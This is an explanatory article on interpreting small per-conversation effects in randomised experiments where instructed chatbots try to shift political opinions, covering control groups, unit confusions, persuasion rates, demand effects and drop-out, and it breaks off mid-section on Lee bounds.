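# How to interpret small per-conversation effects in AI persuasion experiments

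## What these experiments measure and what they have found

AI persuasion experiments are randomised studies in which people hold a text conversation with a chatbot that researchers have instructed to change their minds. The chatbot runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the subject is usually political, such as a policy, candidate or ballot measure. Participants rate their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers report how far the conversation moved the average rating. In the three studies described below, that shift ranges from about 3 to about 15 points. Some readers conclude from a 3-point shift that chatbots barely matter, while others worry about what it could mean for the next close election.

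### One experiment, step by step

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a clean version of the usual design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for survey-takers, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant read one of ten UK policy stances and answered three questions about it on a 0–100 scale. The mean of the three answers is the participant's first rating.

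Software then randomly assigned each participant to either a persuader, which could be an AI or a human, or a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and six turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and one reply. Participants could leave after the second turn. After the conversation, they answered the same three questions again, which gave the second rating.

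The result is a comparison between the groups:

*average effect = mean second rating in the persuaded group − mean second rating in the control group*

In the first two experiments of the series, the AI persuaders had an average effect of 13.9 scale points, where a scale point is one unit on the 0–100 scale.

In practice researchers refine the subtraction a little. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but in any one experiment one group will start slightly ahead. So the analysts fit an equation that takes the first rating into account:

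*second rating = a + b × first rating + T × persuaded + error*

Here "persuaded" equals 1 for people who talked with a persuader and 0 for the control group, and T is the adjusted average effect. Take a hypothetical case. The persuaded group starts at 42 and ends at 55, the control group starts at 40 and ends at 43, and b is 0.9. The raw difference at the end is 12 points. But the persuaded group had a head start of 2 points, of which 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 would have carried over into the second rating anyway. The adjusted effect is 10.2. (The equation that Hackenburg and colleagues used also adjusts for the issue, for the number of conversations the participant had already held, and for lasting differences between individual participants and individual persuaders.)

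Adjusting for people's first ratings also narrows the margin of error, which matters a great deal when effects are small. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. People's first ratings predicted their second ratings so well that the fitted equation accounts for 94% of the variation. The remaining 6% is noise, so the margin of error is about a quarter of its unadjusted size (the square root of 0.06). The US estimate is 2.9 points, give or take 0.9. Using only the second ratings from the same 2,306 people, the estimate would have been roughly 2.9, give or take 3.5, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

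### Why there has to be a control group

Ratings change for reasons unrelated to persuasion. People think harder about a question the second time, or they correct a mistake in their first answer. Dropping the control group would be cheaper, but the before–after change would then include these shifts as well as any persuasion.

One of these drifts is regression to the mean, in which people who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, because part of the extremity was chance. Lin and colleagues asked participants in Canada how likely they were to vote, before and after they talked with a chatbot. Among supporters of the Liberal leader Mark Carney who talked with a pro-Carney chatbot, ratings fell by 1.2 points for those who had first answered 100 and rose by 5.4 points for those who had started lower. A person who answers 100 can only stay there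 or go down, so the fall need not mean that the chatbot discouraged the keenest voters. The researchers favour regression to the mean as the explanation for a similar dip in their Polish data. It could also account for some of the 5.4-point rise. A control group with the same starting ratings would show the same drift, so subtracting the control group's change would remove it.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the study. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants gave no second rating, and in the first two experiments more people dropped out of the groups with human persuaders than out of the AI and control groups. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated bounds on how much this could distort the results, and the AI was still more persuasive than the humans within those bounds.

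The candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues are unusual in that their main estimates involve no neutral group. Half the participants talked with a chatbot for one candidate, half with a chatbot for the opponent, and the reported effect is the gap between the two groups. That gap combines the persuasive effects of both chatbots. If the pro-Carney chatbot moves people *x* points toward Carney, the chatbot for his Conservative rival Pierre Poilievre moves them *y* points toward Poilievre, and everybody would have drifted *d* points toward Poilievre anyway, then the before–after changes toward each chatbot's own candidate are *x* − *d* and *y* + *d*. The gap between the groups is the sum of these changes, *x* + *y*. The drift cancels out, so the gap is solid evidence of the combined effect. How the gap divides between the two chatbots is less certain, because each before–after change still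 includes the drift.

The measured changes in Canada were 4.6 points toward Carney and 5.2 toward Poilievre. In Poland, where the chatbots argued for the presidential candidates Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki, both changes were 5.2. So a Canadian or Polish effect of "about 10 points" most likely means about 5 points per chatbot. If the two American chatbots were equally persuasive, each accounted for about 1.4 points of the 2.9-point US effect. Halving the combined effects makes them roughly comparable with those from a study that used a neutral control group.

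### Two kinds of point

A scale point measures how far opinions moved. It is easy to confuse with a percentage point of people, which is one person in a hundred changing category, for example from not supporting a policy to supporting it. If supporters are the people above the scale's midpoint, and 100 people all move from 30 to 33, the average rises by 3 scale points and the number of supporters stays the same. If three people instead move from 49 to 51 and the other 97 stay put, the average rises by 0.06 scale points, while the share of supporters rises by 3 percentage points.

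Many research papers blur this distinction by using "percentage points" or "pp" for both. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) gives differences in mean ratings "in units of percentage points", and its July 2025 preprint described the rating itself as "a percentage point scale". The 2026 paper adds another meaning, because one "pp" in its experiment on charitable giving is a penny out of a £1 bonus.

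Gaps measured in scale points and in percentage points are sometimes numerically similar, but not always. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, the gap in candidate preference was 2.9 scale points, and the gap in the share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points. In Poland, the preference gap was 9.9 scale points, but the gap in the share who intended to vote for Nawrocki in the first round was only 6.3 percentage points.

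### What the three studies found

The table gives the immediate effects, measured right after the conversation. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Participants and topic | What the researchers compared | Immediate effect (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US | 2,306 people; Harris or Trump | Two opposing chatbots, three rounds of messages | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
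| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 1,530 people; Carney or Poilievre | Two opposing chatbots | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 2,118 people; Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | Two opposing chatbots | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts | 99 strong opponents of legalising psychedelics | Persuasive chatbot and control group | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 UK adults; 707 political stances; 19 models | Persuasive chatbot and control group; average of 7 turns and 9 minutes | 9.4 in the average condition; 15.2 among people who initially disagreed |
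| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 people across three experiments; 10 UK policy stances; 6 models | Persuasive chatbot and neutral chat; median of 6 turns and 14 minutes | 13.9 in the first two experiments |

The Canadian and Polish figures come from the 766 Canadian and 523 Polish participants whose chatbots had standard instructions. Other participants talked with chatbots instructed to avoid facts and evidence, and for them the gap was smaller, at about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Even within one experiment, then, a chatbot's persuasive effect depends on how it argues.

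### Why "a few points" fits some results and not others

The phrase "small per-conversation effects" fits the American presidential experiment well but the British policy experiments badly. The difference grows when the candidate figures are halved to give the effect per chatbot, which is roughly 1.4 points in the US and 5 in Canada and Poland, compared with 9 to 14 points on policy stances.

The subject of the conversation probably explains a good part of this. A referee for the candidate study noted, in the *Peer Review File* released by Nature, that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump especially inspires strong opinions. A chatbot can tell people little about him that they haven't already considered. Few people have spent years forming a view on a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelics, and the effects there were several times larger.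 Support rose 14.8 points among strong opponents and fell 5.6 points among strong supporters. Among people in between, the gap between two opposing chatbots was 22.7 points. These groups were small and the margins of error wide, but even the low end of the range for strong opponents is 6 points.

The US experiment provides weak evidence of the same thing. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted that the chatbots persuaded more when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality. The regression that Lin and colleagues published implies effects of about 3.8 points for policy and 2.0 for personality, assuming participants were split evenly between the two kinds of conversation.

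Still, people were not randomly assigned to a candidate study or a policy study, and the experiments differ in country, year, AI model, prompt and length. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. Participants' expectations may differ too. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the candidate study, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The 2026 participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

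The average effect also depends on who is included. In the 2025 UK experiments, it was 9.4 points for everybody and 15.2 for people who disagreed with the stance at the start, about 60% more. This is partly because someone who already rates a policy at 92 out of 100 can rise by at most 8 points. In the candidate experiments, opponents of the chatbot's candidate also moved more than supporters. An abstract that leads with the effect on opponents will therefore show a bigger number than one that leads with the effect on the whole sample, even if the data are the same.

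In the 2026 paper, 48% of participants who initially opposed their assigned stance supported it after talking with the AI. This figure is a share of people, so it cannot be compared with the 13.9 scale points. It is also a before–after figure, and some of those people would have switched to support if asked again without any persuasion. The comparison with human persuaders, who won over between 24% and 34% of opponents, is firmer evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues put the AI's lead at 16.5 percentage points in the share of people won over.

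Newer models have tended to produce larger effects, although not consistently. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.6 points to its effect. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed were about the same size, produced effects of 8.6 points (August 2024) and 11.8 points (March 2025). The later version also had a larger effect than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which the researchers believed were considerably bigger models. They attribute such differences to the additional training that developers give a model after the first, most expensive stage.

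The 2026 experiments used models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but not all of the rise from 9.4 to 13.9 points is due to a year of progress in AI. The 2025 average covers eight persuasion strategies and many small, weak models. The 2026 team told every model to supply facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best the year before. With that instruction, the 2025 effect was already 10.6 points. The remaining 3.3 points reflect everything else that changed, including longer conversations and a list of ten policy stances that championship debaters had picked as the ones they expected to argue best. Better models may well account for most of those 3.3 points, but we can't separate their effect from that of the other changes using this comparison.

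The effect also depends on the format in which people encounter the AI. When the 2026 study slowed the models to human speed, with replies of about 50 words after a wait of a minute and a half, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points. Without those limits, the same models wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. In the 2025 study, reading a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o moved participants by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 2.9. An effect measured in one format does not carry over to a chatbot that people use in a different one.

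Well-informed readers of these studies disagree about how much a shift of this size matters. Vargiu and Nai called the effects in the candidate study "striking", partly because they exceed the average effect of political advertising. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science on both 2025 papers, described AI as "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". One referee in the *Peer Review File* doubted that 2 or 3 points on a 0–100 scale would mean much in a national election full of competing messages. Another pointed out that a committed partisan who moves from 100 to 98 has not conceded much, and asked how many people had crossed 50.

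## Translating points on a scale into opinions held and votes

To work out how many people crossed 50, as the referee asked, a reader needs to know where people stood before the conversation as well as the average effect. Depending on those starting positions, a 3-point average rise can add nearly five supporters per hundred people or none.

### Standardised effects and Cohen's labels

Psychologists often convert an average effect into a standardised effect by dividing it by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely people's ratings spread around the mean. Take a hypothetical policy on which ratings have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 25, and suppose that a conversation adds 3 points to the average:

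*standardised effect = average effect ÷ standard deviation = 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12*

Standardising an effect makes it possible to compare a result from a 0–100 slider with one from a seven-point scale. The familiar labels for standardised effects are a poor test of whether an effect matters, partly because a standardised effect depends on how divided people are as well as on how far they move. The labels come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large in his 1969 textbook on statistical power, so 0.12 falls below "small". Cohen offered them to researchers who were planning a study and had no better guide to the size of effect to expect.

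In the American candidate experiment, Lin and colleagues' published regression implies a standard deviation of about 43 points for candidate preference, because most people sat near one end or the other of the Harris–Trump scale. The 2.9-point gap between the two chatbots is therefore a standardised effect of about 0.07. In a less divided country with a standard deviation of 25 points, the same gap would be a standardised effect of about 0.12, even though people had moved no further.

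Some researchers instead divide by the spread that remains after accounting for people's first ratings. In the American data that is only about 11 points, which would raise the standardised effect from 0.07 to 0.27, enough to count as "small". Readers therefore need to know what the researchers divided by to interpret a standardised effect. Even then, the ratio doesn't show how many people will have the conversation or how close the vote is.

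### How many people cross 50

To count supporters in the hypothetical case, suppose that the ratings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that everyone moves up by exactly 3 points. Then

*share above 50 = 1 − Φ((50 − mean) ÷ standard deviation)*

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Before the conversation, 50 is 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, and 42.1% of people are above it. Afterwards the mean is 48, so 50 is only 0.08 standard deviations away, and the share is 46.8%. The 3-point rise has added 4.7 percentage points of people. (The bell curve is an approximation here, because it puts about 5% of people beyond the ends of the scale.)

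The people who cross are the ones who started between 47 and 50. That suggests a shortcut that works for small shifts and any shape of distribution:

*new supporters per 100 people ≈ shift in scale points × number of people per 100 at each scale point just below 50*

In this case, about 1.6 of every 100 people are at each of those scale points, so a 3-point shift adds just under five supporters per 100.

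Suppose instead that opinions form two clusters, with four-sevenths of people near 15 and three-sevenths near 85, and a standard deviation of 8 points within each cluster. The mean is still 45, but when everyone moves up by 3 points, fewer than two people in 100,000 cross the midpoint, because almost nobody was near it. Even if everyone in the lower cluster moved up by 20 points, fewer than two people in a hundred would cross. The average effect would then be 11.4 scale points, or 0.32 standard deviations. By Cohen's labels, that is larger than the 0.12 in the bell-shaped case, but it produces less than half as many new supporters.

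The number of supporters gained from a one-point shift therefore depends on the starting distribution and on whether an answer of exactly 50 counts as support. Many people give that answer to slider questions. If 10% of participants do so and only answers above 50 count as support, raising each of their answers by one point turns all of them into supporters. The same shift adds no supporters from this group if 50 already counts as support.

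These examples assume that everyone moves by the same amount, but an average effect alone can't show that. If a few people move a long way, many more people in a divided population can change sides than the two-cluster example suggests.

### The persuasion rate

A rise from 42.1% to 46.8% can also look smaller than it is, because 42.1% of people were supporters already and the chatbot had no chance to convert them. Economists deal with this by calculating a persuasion rate, the share of people not already holding a position who adopt it because of the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of the evidence on advertising, campaigning and similar efforts, used this formula:

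*persuasion rate = (yT − yC) ÷ (eT − eC) × 1 ÷ (1 − y0)*

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants. The shares of each group that received the message are eT and eC, and y0 is the share that would have acted that way with no message. When researchers can't observe y0, they usually substitute yC.

The formula comes from a simple model. The share of each group that acts equals the share that would have acted anyway, plus the persuasion rate times the share that received the message and would not otherwise have acted. Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and rearranging gives the formula above.

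A small rise in turnout can reflect a high persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached who changed their behavior, among those who would not have acted anyway. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the target group received the mailing, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

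In a chatbot experiment, everyone in the treatment group normally has the conversation and nobody in the control group does, so eT − eC is 1. For the hypothetical policy, the persuasion rate is (0.468 − 0.421) ÷ (1 − 0.421), or about 8%. The table compares this result with those for other hypothetical starting distributions. In every row, everyone moves up 3 scale points.

| Starting ratings (hypothetical) | Standardised effect | Above 50 before | Above 50 after | Persuasion rate |
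|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, mean 45, standard deviation 25 | 0.12 | 42.1% | 46.8% | 8% |
| Bell-shaped, mean 45, standard deviation 15 | 0.20 | 36.9% | 44.7% | 12% |
| Bell-shaped, mean 30, standard deviation 20 | 0.15 | 15.9% | 19.8% | 5% |
| Two clusters, near 15 and near 85 | 0.08 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 0% |

The persuasion rate is a net figure, so the share of people a chatbot wins over may be higher. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the quantity that most readers probably have in mind: among people who would not act without the message, the share who do act with it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so we can calculate this quantity from the final shares only if the message puts nobody off. In the hypothetical case, if some of the original supporters backed away, the chatbot must have won over more people to reach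 46.8%. The share it won over could be at most 46.8 ÷ 57.9, or 81%, and only if every original supporter defected.

Nothing that extreme is plausible, but some backing away probably does happen. In Poland, when the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had instructions to avoid facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent. (That is a before–after change, so regression to the mean may explain some of it.)

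Jun and Lee also warn that the usual formula often overstates the true rate. This happens when people choose whether to receive a message, as with a leaflet or a television channel. It is much less of a worry when researchers assign the conversation at random and nearly everybody completes it.

Comparing these rates can also mislead because they measure different outcomes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow excluded studies that mainly measured self-reported attitudes. One of their examples is a 1920s experiment in which a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% to 42%, a persuasion rate of 13.4%. Registering to vote is an action, whereas the 8% in the hypothetical case are people who moved a slider past its midpoint.

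The British before–after figure of 48% is the share of initial opponents who were won over. It isn't a persuasion rate either, because a persuasion rate also includes undecided people in the group still to be persuaded.

### The same conversations in different units

Real results show the same pattern as the hypothetical ones. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, reported effects both as movement on a scale and as new supporters. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people recruited through Prolific, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee that American state colleges charge residents. The control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated three statements about immigrants and college costs on a five-point scale from "strongly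 disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers averaged the three answers.

The chatbot's average effect was 0.363 on this index. A scale from 1 to 5 is four units long, so the equivalent on a 0–100 scale is 0.363 ÷ 4 × 100, or about 9 points. This conversion turns one step on the five-point scale into 25 points, but someone who moves from "neutral" to "agree" might not have moved a slider that far.

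The researchers also counted supporters, meaning people who chose either of the two agreeing answers. The paper's text says that support for in-state tuition rose by about 13 percentage points, but its appendix gives 15.5 for the same item, and 9.7 and 12.0 for the other two. The appendix figure for tuition is probably correct, because the text also gives 13 points for a persuasive video the researchers tested, while the appendix and a questionnaire they sent to campaign experts both give about 16. Either way, a reader could truthfully describe this experiment's effect as "0.36 points", "9 points" or "13 to 16 points".

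Counting supporters on a five-point scale misses a lot of opinion change. On the stretched 100-point scale, someone who moves 50 points from "strongly disagree" to "neutral" isn't counted as a new supporter, but someone who moves 25 points from "neutral" to "agree" is.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a larger follow-up by three of the same researchers. The table compares its first experiment with the second experiment from 2025. All effects are relative to a control group.

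| Experiment | What the chatbot argued | Effect on the 1–5 scale | Stretched to 0–100 | New supporters (percentage points of people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet | For in-state tuition | 0.476 | 11.9 | 20.3 |
| Same | Against a $15 minimum wage | 0.434 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Same | For transgender people's choice of restroom | 0.212 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Chen and colleagues (2026), four models combined | For in-state tuition | 0.569 | 14.2 | 20.3 |
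| Same | Against a $15 minimum wage | 0.519 | 13.0 | 13.6 |

On tuition, each point of movement on the stretched scale came with about 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points of new supporters, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 on the other two policies. This is most likely because more people started just short of agreeing with the tuition policy.

The choice of unit can also change a comparison. Between the two tuition experiments, the shift on the scale grew from 11.9 to 14.2 points, but the gain in supporters was 20.3 percentage points both times. In the 2026 minimum-wage results, GPT-4.1 moved people further than Grok 4 did (13.0 points against 11.5) but produced fewer new opponents of the increase (11.7 percentage points against 12.7). These differences are small enough to be chance, so they are weak evidence about the models, but they show that a ranking can reverse when researchers count people who changed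 sides instead of measuring the shift in points.

People who initially disagreed can move more on the scale than the whole sample, yet show a smaller increase in support. In the 2025 tuition experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initial opponents moved 13.6 points on the stretched scale, compared with 11.9 for the whole sample. But only 16.9% more of them became supporters, compared with 20.3% for the whole sample. Opponents have more room to move, but they also have to move further before they count as supporters.

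Unit labels can mislead readers who do these conversions themselves. The 2026 paper describes its 20.3-percentage-point rise in tuition support as "0.203 scale points", although the figure is a share of people. A reader who took it as movement on the five-point scale would calculate a shift of about 5 points out of 100, roughly a third of the true shift.

### From preference to votes

In an election, the closest equivalent to crossing 50 is switching candidates. Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, and the supplement reports their answers. As before, each figure is the difference between people who talked with opposing chatbots, and brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

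| Election | Gap in preference (scale points) | Gap in vote choice (percentage points of people) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 2.9 | Harris 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4); Trump 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8); Poilievre 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4); Nawrocki 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |
| Poland, runoff | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 11.4 (6.5 to 16.2); Nawrocki 13.3 (8.1 to 18.4) |

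The Polish rows describe the same people after the same conversations. In the first round they could choose among several candidates, so someone could warm to Nawrocki and still vote for a third person. A runoff has only two candidates, and there the estimated gap for Nawrocki doubles. The margins of error are wide, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The American result is more surprising. With opinion so divided, a uniform shift of 2.9 points should have changed very few votes, yet the gap in vote choice is about as large as the gap in preference. The shift therefore probably wasn't uniform. Roughly one participant in ten chose neither Harris nor Trump, and a small push could have changed some of those answers. Lin and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the chatbots won over some opponents and strengthened support among some people already on their side. They decided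 on this analysis of American vote choice after seeing the data, so it deserves a little less weight than the preference result.

A candidate's share of the vote is also different from the candidate's lead. The American gaps add up to a difference of 5.3 percentage points in the lead, because one group had more Harris voters and fewer Trump voters than the other. If each chatbot caused half of this difference, each shifted the lead by about 2.6 points. On the same assumption, the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share from about 50% to 51.5%, which is a persuasion rate of 3%.

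Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the US, Trump supporters rated their likelihood 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot than with the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gap for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. These gaps came mostly from people who weren't already certain to vote, among whom they were 4.0 and 5.2 points.

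Results from the other two countries only partly support this. In Canada, neither side's supporters showed a clear effect. In Poland, the gap was 4.4 points for Trzaskowski's supporters and an estimated −2.0 points for Nawrocki's, though the margin of error for the second figure includes zero.

Converting one of an opponent's supporters does more for a candidate's lead than getting one extra supporter to vote, because it also takes a vote away from the other side. Imagine 1,000 people, split evenly between candidates A and B, who each have an 80% chance of voting. Each candidate can expect 400 votes. If a chatbot raises the chance of voting by 2 points among A's 500 supporters, A gains 10 votes and leads by 10. If it instead converts 10 of B's supporters, A gains 8 votes and B loses 8, so A leads by 16.

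### What a paper should report

Many of the difficulties above would disappear if papers routinely published a few extra numbers:

- The average effect in the scale's original units, with its margin of error, the exact question and the two ends of the scale.
- The standard deviation of the control group's ratings, so that readers can calculate standardised effects in the same way for every study.
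- The number of people in each ten-point band of the scale, before and after the conversation, for each group. People who answered exactly 50 need their own row.
- The final share of supporters in each group, using a definition of "supporter" that the researchers chose before they saw the data. Chen and colleagues did this for their 2026 experiments.
- A count, for both the persuaded group and the control group, of how many people went from opposed or neutral to supportive and how many went the other way.
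- The share of each group that had the conversation, and what the comparison group did instead. Studies that pit two chatbots against each other would ideally include a neutral group too.
- For elections, the share choosing every option, including other candidates and not voting, alongside the likelihood of voting.

If there is room for only one of these besides the average effect, the ten-point bands are the best choice. Readers can use them to estimate the standard deviation, choose their own cutoff for "supporter", and see how many people were close enough to that cutoff for a shift of a few points to move them across it.

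## Checking that a small shift is a real change of opinion, and whether people act on it

Someone who moves a slider from 49 to 52 counts as a new supporter, whether the chatbot changed their mind or they were just being polite to the researchers. When the average effect is 3 points, a little politeness, carelessness or selective drop-out could account for much of it. A control group solves only some of these problems. Even people who do change their minds may not act differently.

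### Guessing what the researchers want

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is testing and give the answers they think will confirm it. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic, such as recycling, doesn't remove this effect. Both groups answer the same policy question twice, but only the treatment group has just spent ten minutes hearing one side of it, so only they can easily tell which answer would confirm the hypothesis. Comparing two groups whose chatbots argue opposite sides doesn't remove the effect either, because participants who agree with their chatbot out of politeness move the two groups further apart.

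Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much this matters in ordinary survey experiments, where people read a short text and answer questions. They repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the hypothesis was. If participants try to help, the treatment should appear to work better among people who know what the researchers expect:

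*change due to demand = effect among people told the hypothesis − effect among people told nothing*

On average, the change was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

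Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes three studies on Prolific in which learning the hypothesis didn't change people's behaviour, judgments or attitudes. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited.

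Even a limited demand effect can be as large as the effects at issue here. Mummolo and Peterson calculated a worst case for demand, using people who had guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment without help. In the next experiment, the treatment effect was 6 points larger among these people than among everyone else, on a scale converted to 0–100. The difference could easily be chance, but if it was all due to demand, and 38% of participants were good guessers, demand would inflate the average effect by 0.38 × 6, or about 2.3 points. The researchers concluded that demand is unlikely to distort results much "except in studies attempting to detect very small treatment effects", which would include an experiment that finds a shift of 2 or 3 points.

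Experiments that deliberately induce demand suggest its effect is of a similar size. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, told some participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower amount than they normally would. On Prolific, this moved choices by about 0.10 standard deviations in the requested direction. On an opinion scale with a hypothetical standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 2.5 points. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks, or about 3 points on the same scale.

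An outright request for a favour is a stronger push than participants normally get, so these figures probably overstate the problem in a typical study. On the other hand, Winichakul and colleagues used tasks that involved money, such as pricing lotteries and giving to a food bank. Participants may oblige researchers more readily when they only have to move a slider, because that can't cost them money.

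The reassuring results may not apply to chatbots. A 2019 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention*, raises the possibility that many survey participants pay too little attention to work out what the researchers want. In Mummolo and Peterson's first survey, stating the hypothesis outright raised the share of people who could later identify it by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If knowing it had changed those people's answers by 10 points, the average would have moved by less than 2, which is easy to miss. People who have typed replies to a chatbot for ten minutes have probably been paying more attention. They may also feel social pressure to concede a point, which a paragraph of text doesn't create.

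The best evidence that demand doesn't explain the larger chatbot effects comes from comparing persuaders. In the 2026 contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between AI and human persuaders, where participants didn't know which kind they had, ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points relative to the control group, and the AI shifted them 8.2 points further. If participants are equally polite to every persuader, and the ordinary people's arguments didn't backfire, politeness can explain at most 4.7 points of the AI's effect. (Participants might be more obliging to a persuader who writes long, fluent messages, so this isn't a strict ceiling.)

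The 2.9-point gap in the American candidate experiment is small enough that demand effects could in principle account for most of it, and the immediate ratings alone can't show whether they did.

Hiding a study's purpose helps less in a persuasion experiment than in an ordinary survey. Researchers can mix the important question in with unrelated ones, but someone who has just argued about a policy will probably notice being asked about it again. A better check is to repeat the question later, ideally in a survey that appears unconnected. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that effects that persist for months are hard to explain as participants saying what researchers want to hear.

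### Asking the same question twice

Asking people for their opinion before and after the conversation makes the study's purpose easier to guess, which could inflate the measured effect. But people may also stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would shrink it.

In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared asking a question once with asking it twice in six experiments, and found that asking twice introduced little or no bias. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a larger test with 13,163 American adults. Across six experiments in three samples, they randomly assigned people to answer each question once or twice.

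Asking twice gave a smaller effect than asking once in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Nine of the comparisons came from experiments with separate treatment and control groups, as in the chatbot studies, and in those the effect was about a quarter smaller on average, or 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Jordan and colleagues call the bias small and still recommend asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs it.

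Asking twice is therefore more likely to hide part of a real shift than to create a false one. But the treatments in these experiments were a sentence or a short passage, and the bias may be different after a long conversation, so adding a third to every chatbot effect to correct for it would be a mistake.

### Careless answers

Some participants drag the slider anywhere to finish quickly. If they are equally common in both groups, comparing the groups cancels any average drift they cause, but their random answers still widen the margin of error. Careless participants also dilute the effect, because they can't be persuaded by messages they didn't read. In a hypothetical study where a fifth of participants ignore the conversation and the rest move by 3.75 points, the average effect is 0.8 × 3.75, or 3 points.

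How careless participants are depends on where researchers find them. Jordan and colleagues put six quality checks in their surveys. About 1% of people from Prolific failed at least two of them, compared with 12% from Lucid, another source of online participants. The UK chatbot experiments used Prolific, so carelessness probably diluted their results only modestly.

Careless answers can create a false effect if they are more common in one group. Suppose people start at an average of 30, and a long argument tires a tenth of the treatment group so much that they leave the slider at its default of 50. Their ratings rise by an average of 20 points, which raises the whole group's average by 2 points without persuading anyone. If the control chat is equally tiring, the control group's average rises by the same amount, and comparing the two groups cancels the false effect. A neutral conversation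 of similar length is therefore a better control than no conversation.

Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the groups on completion times and on the share of people who answer exactly 50. Averaging answers to several questions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, reduces random error. Attention checks should come before the conversation. Excluding people for failing a later check can make the groups different, because the conversation may affect who fails.

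Asking participants whether they changed their minds is a poor check. In one experiment by Clifford and colleagues, many students whose answers had changed reported no change of opinion. They may have answered carelessly, or their opinions may have shifted without their noticing.

### People who leave before the end

Drop-out can bias the results even when there is a control group. If a pushy chatbot drives away the people who resist it most, the remaining participants will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind.

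Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much damage this could do. The method removes enough people from the group with less drop-out to make the two groups comparable:

*share to remove = (higher completion rate − lower completion rate) ÷ higher completion rate*

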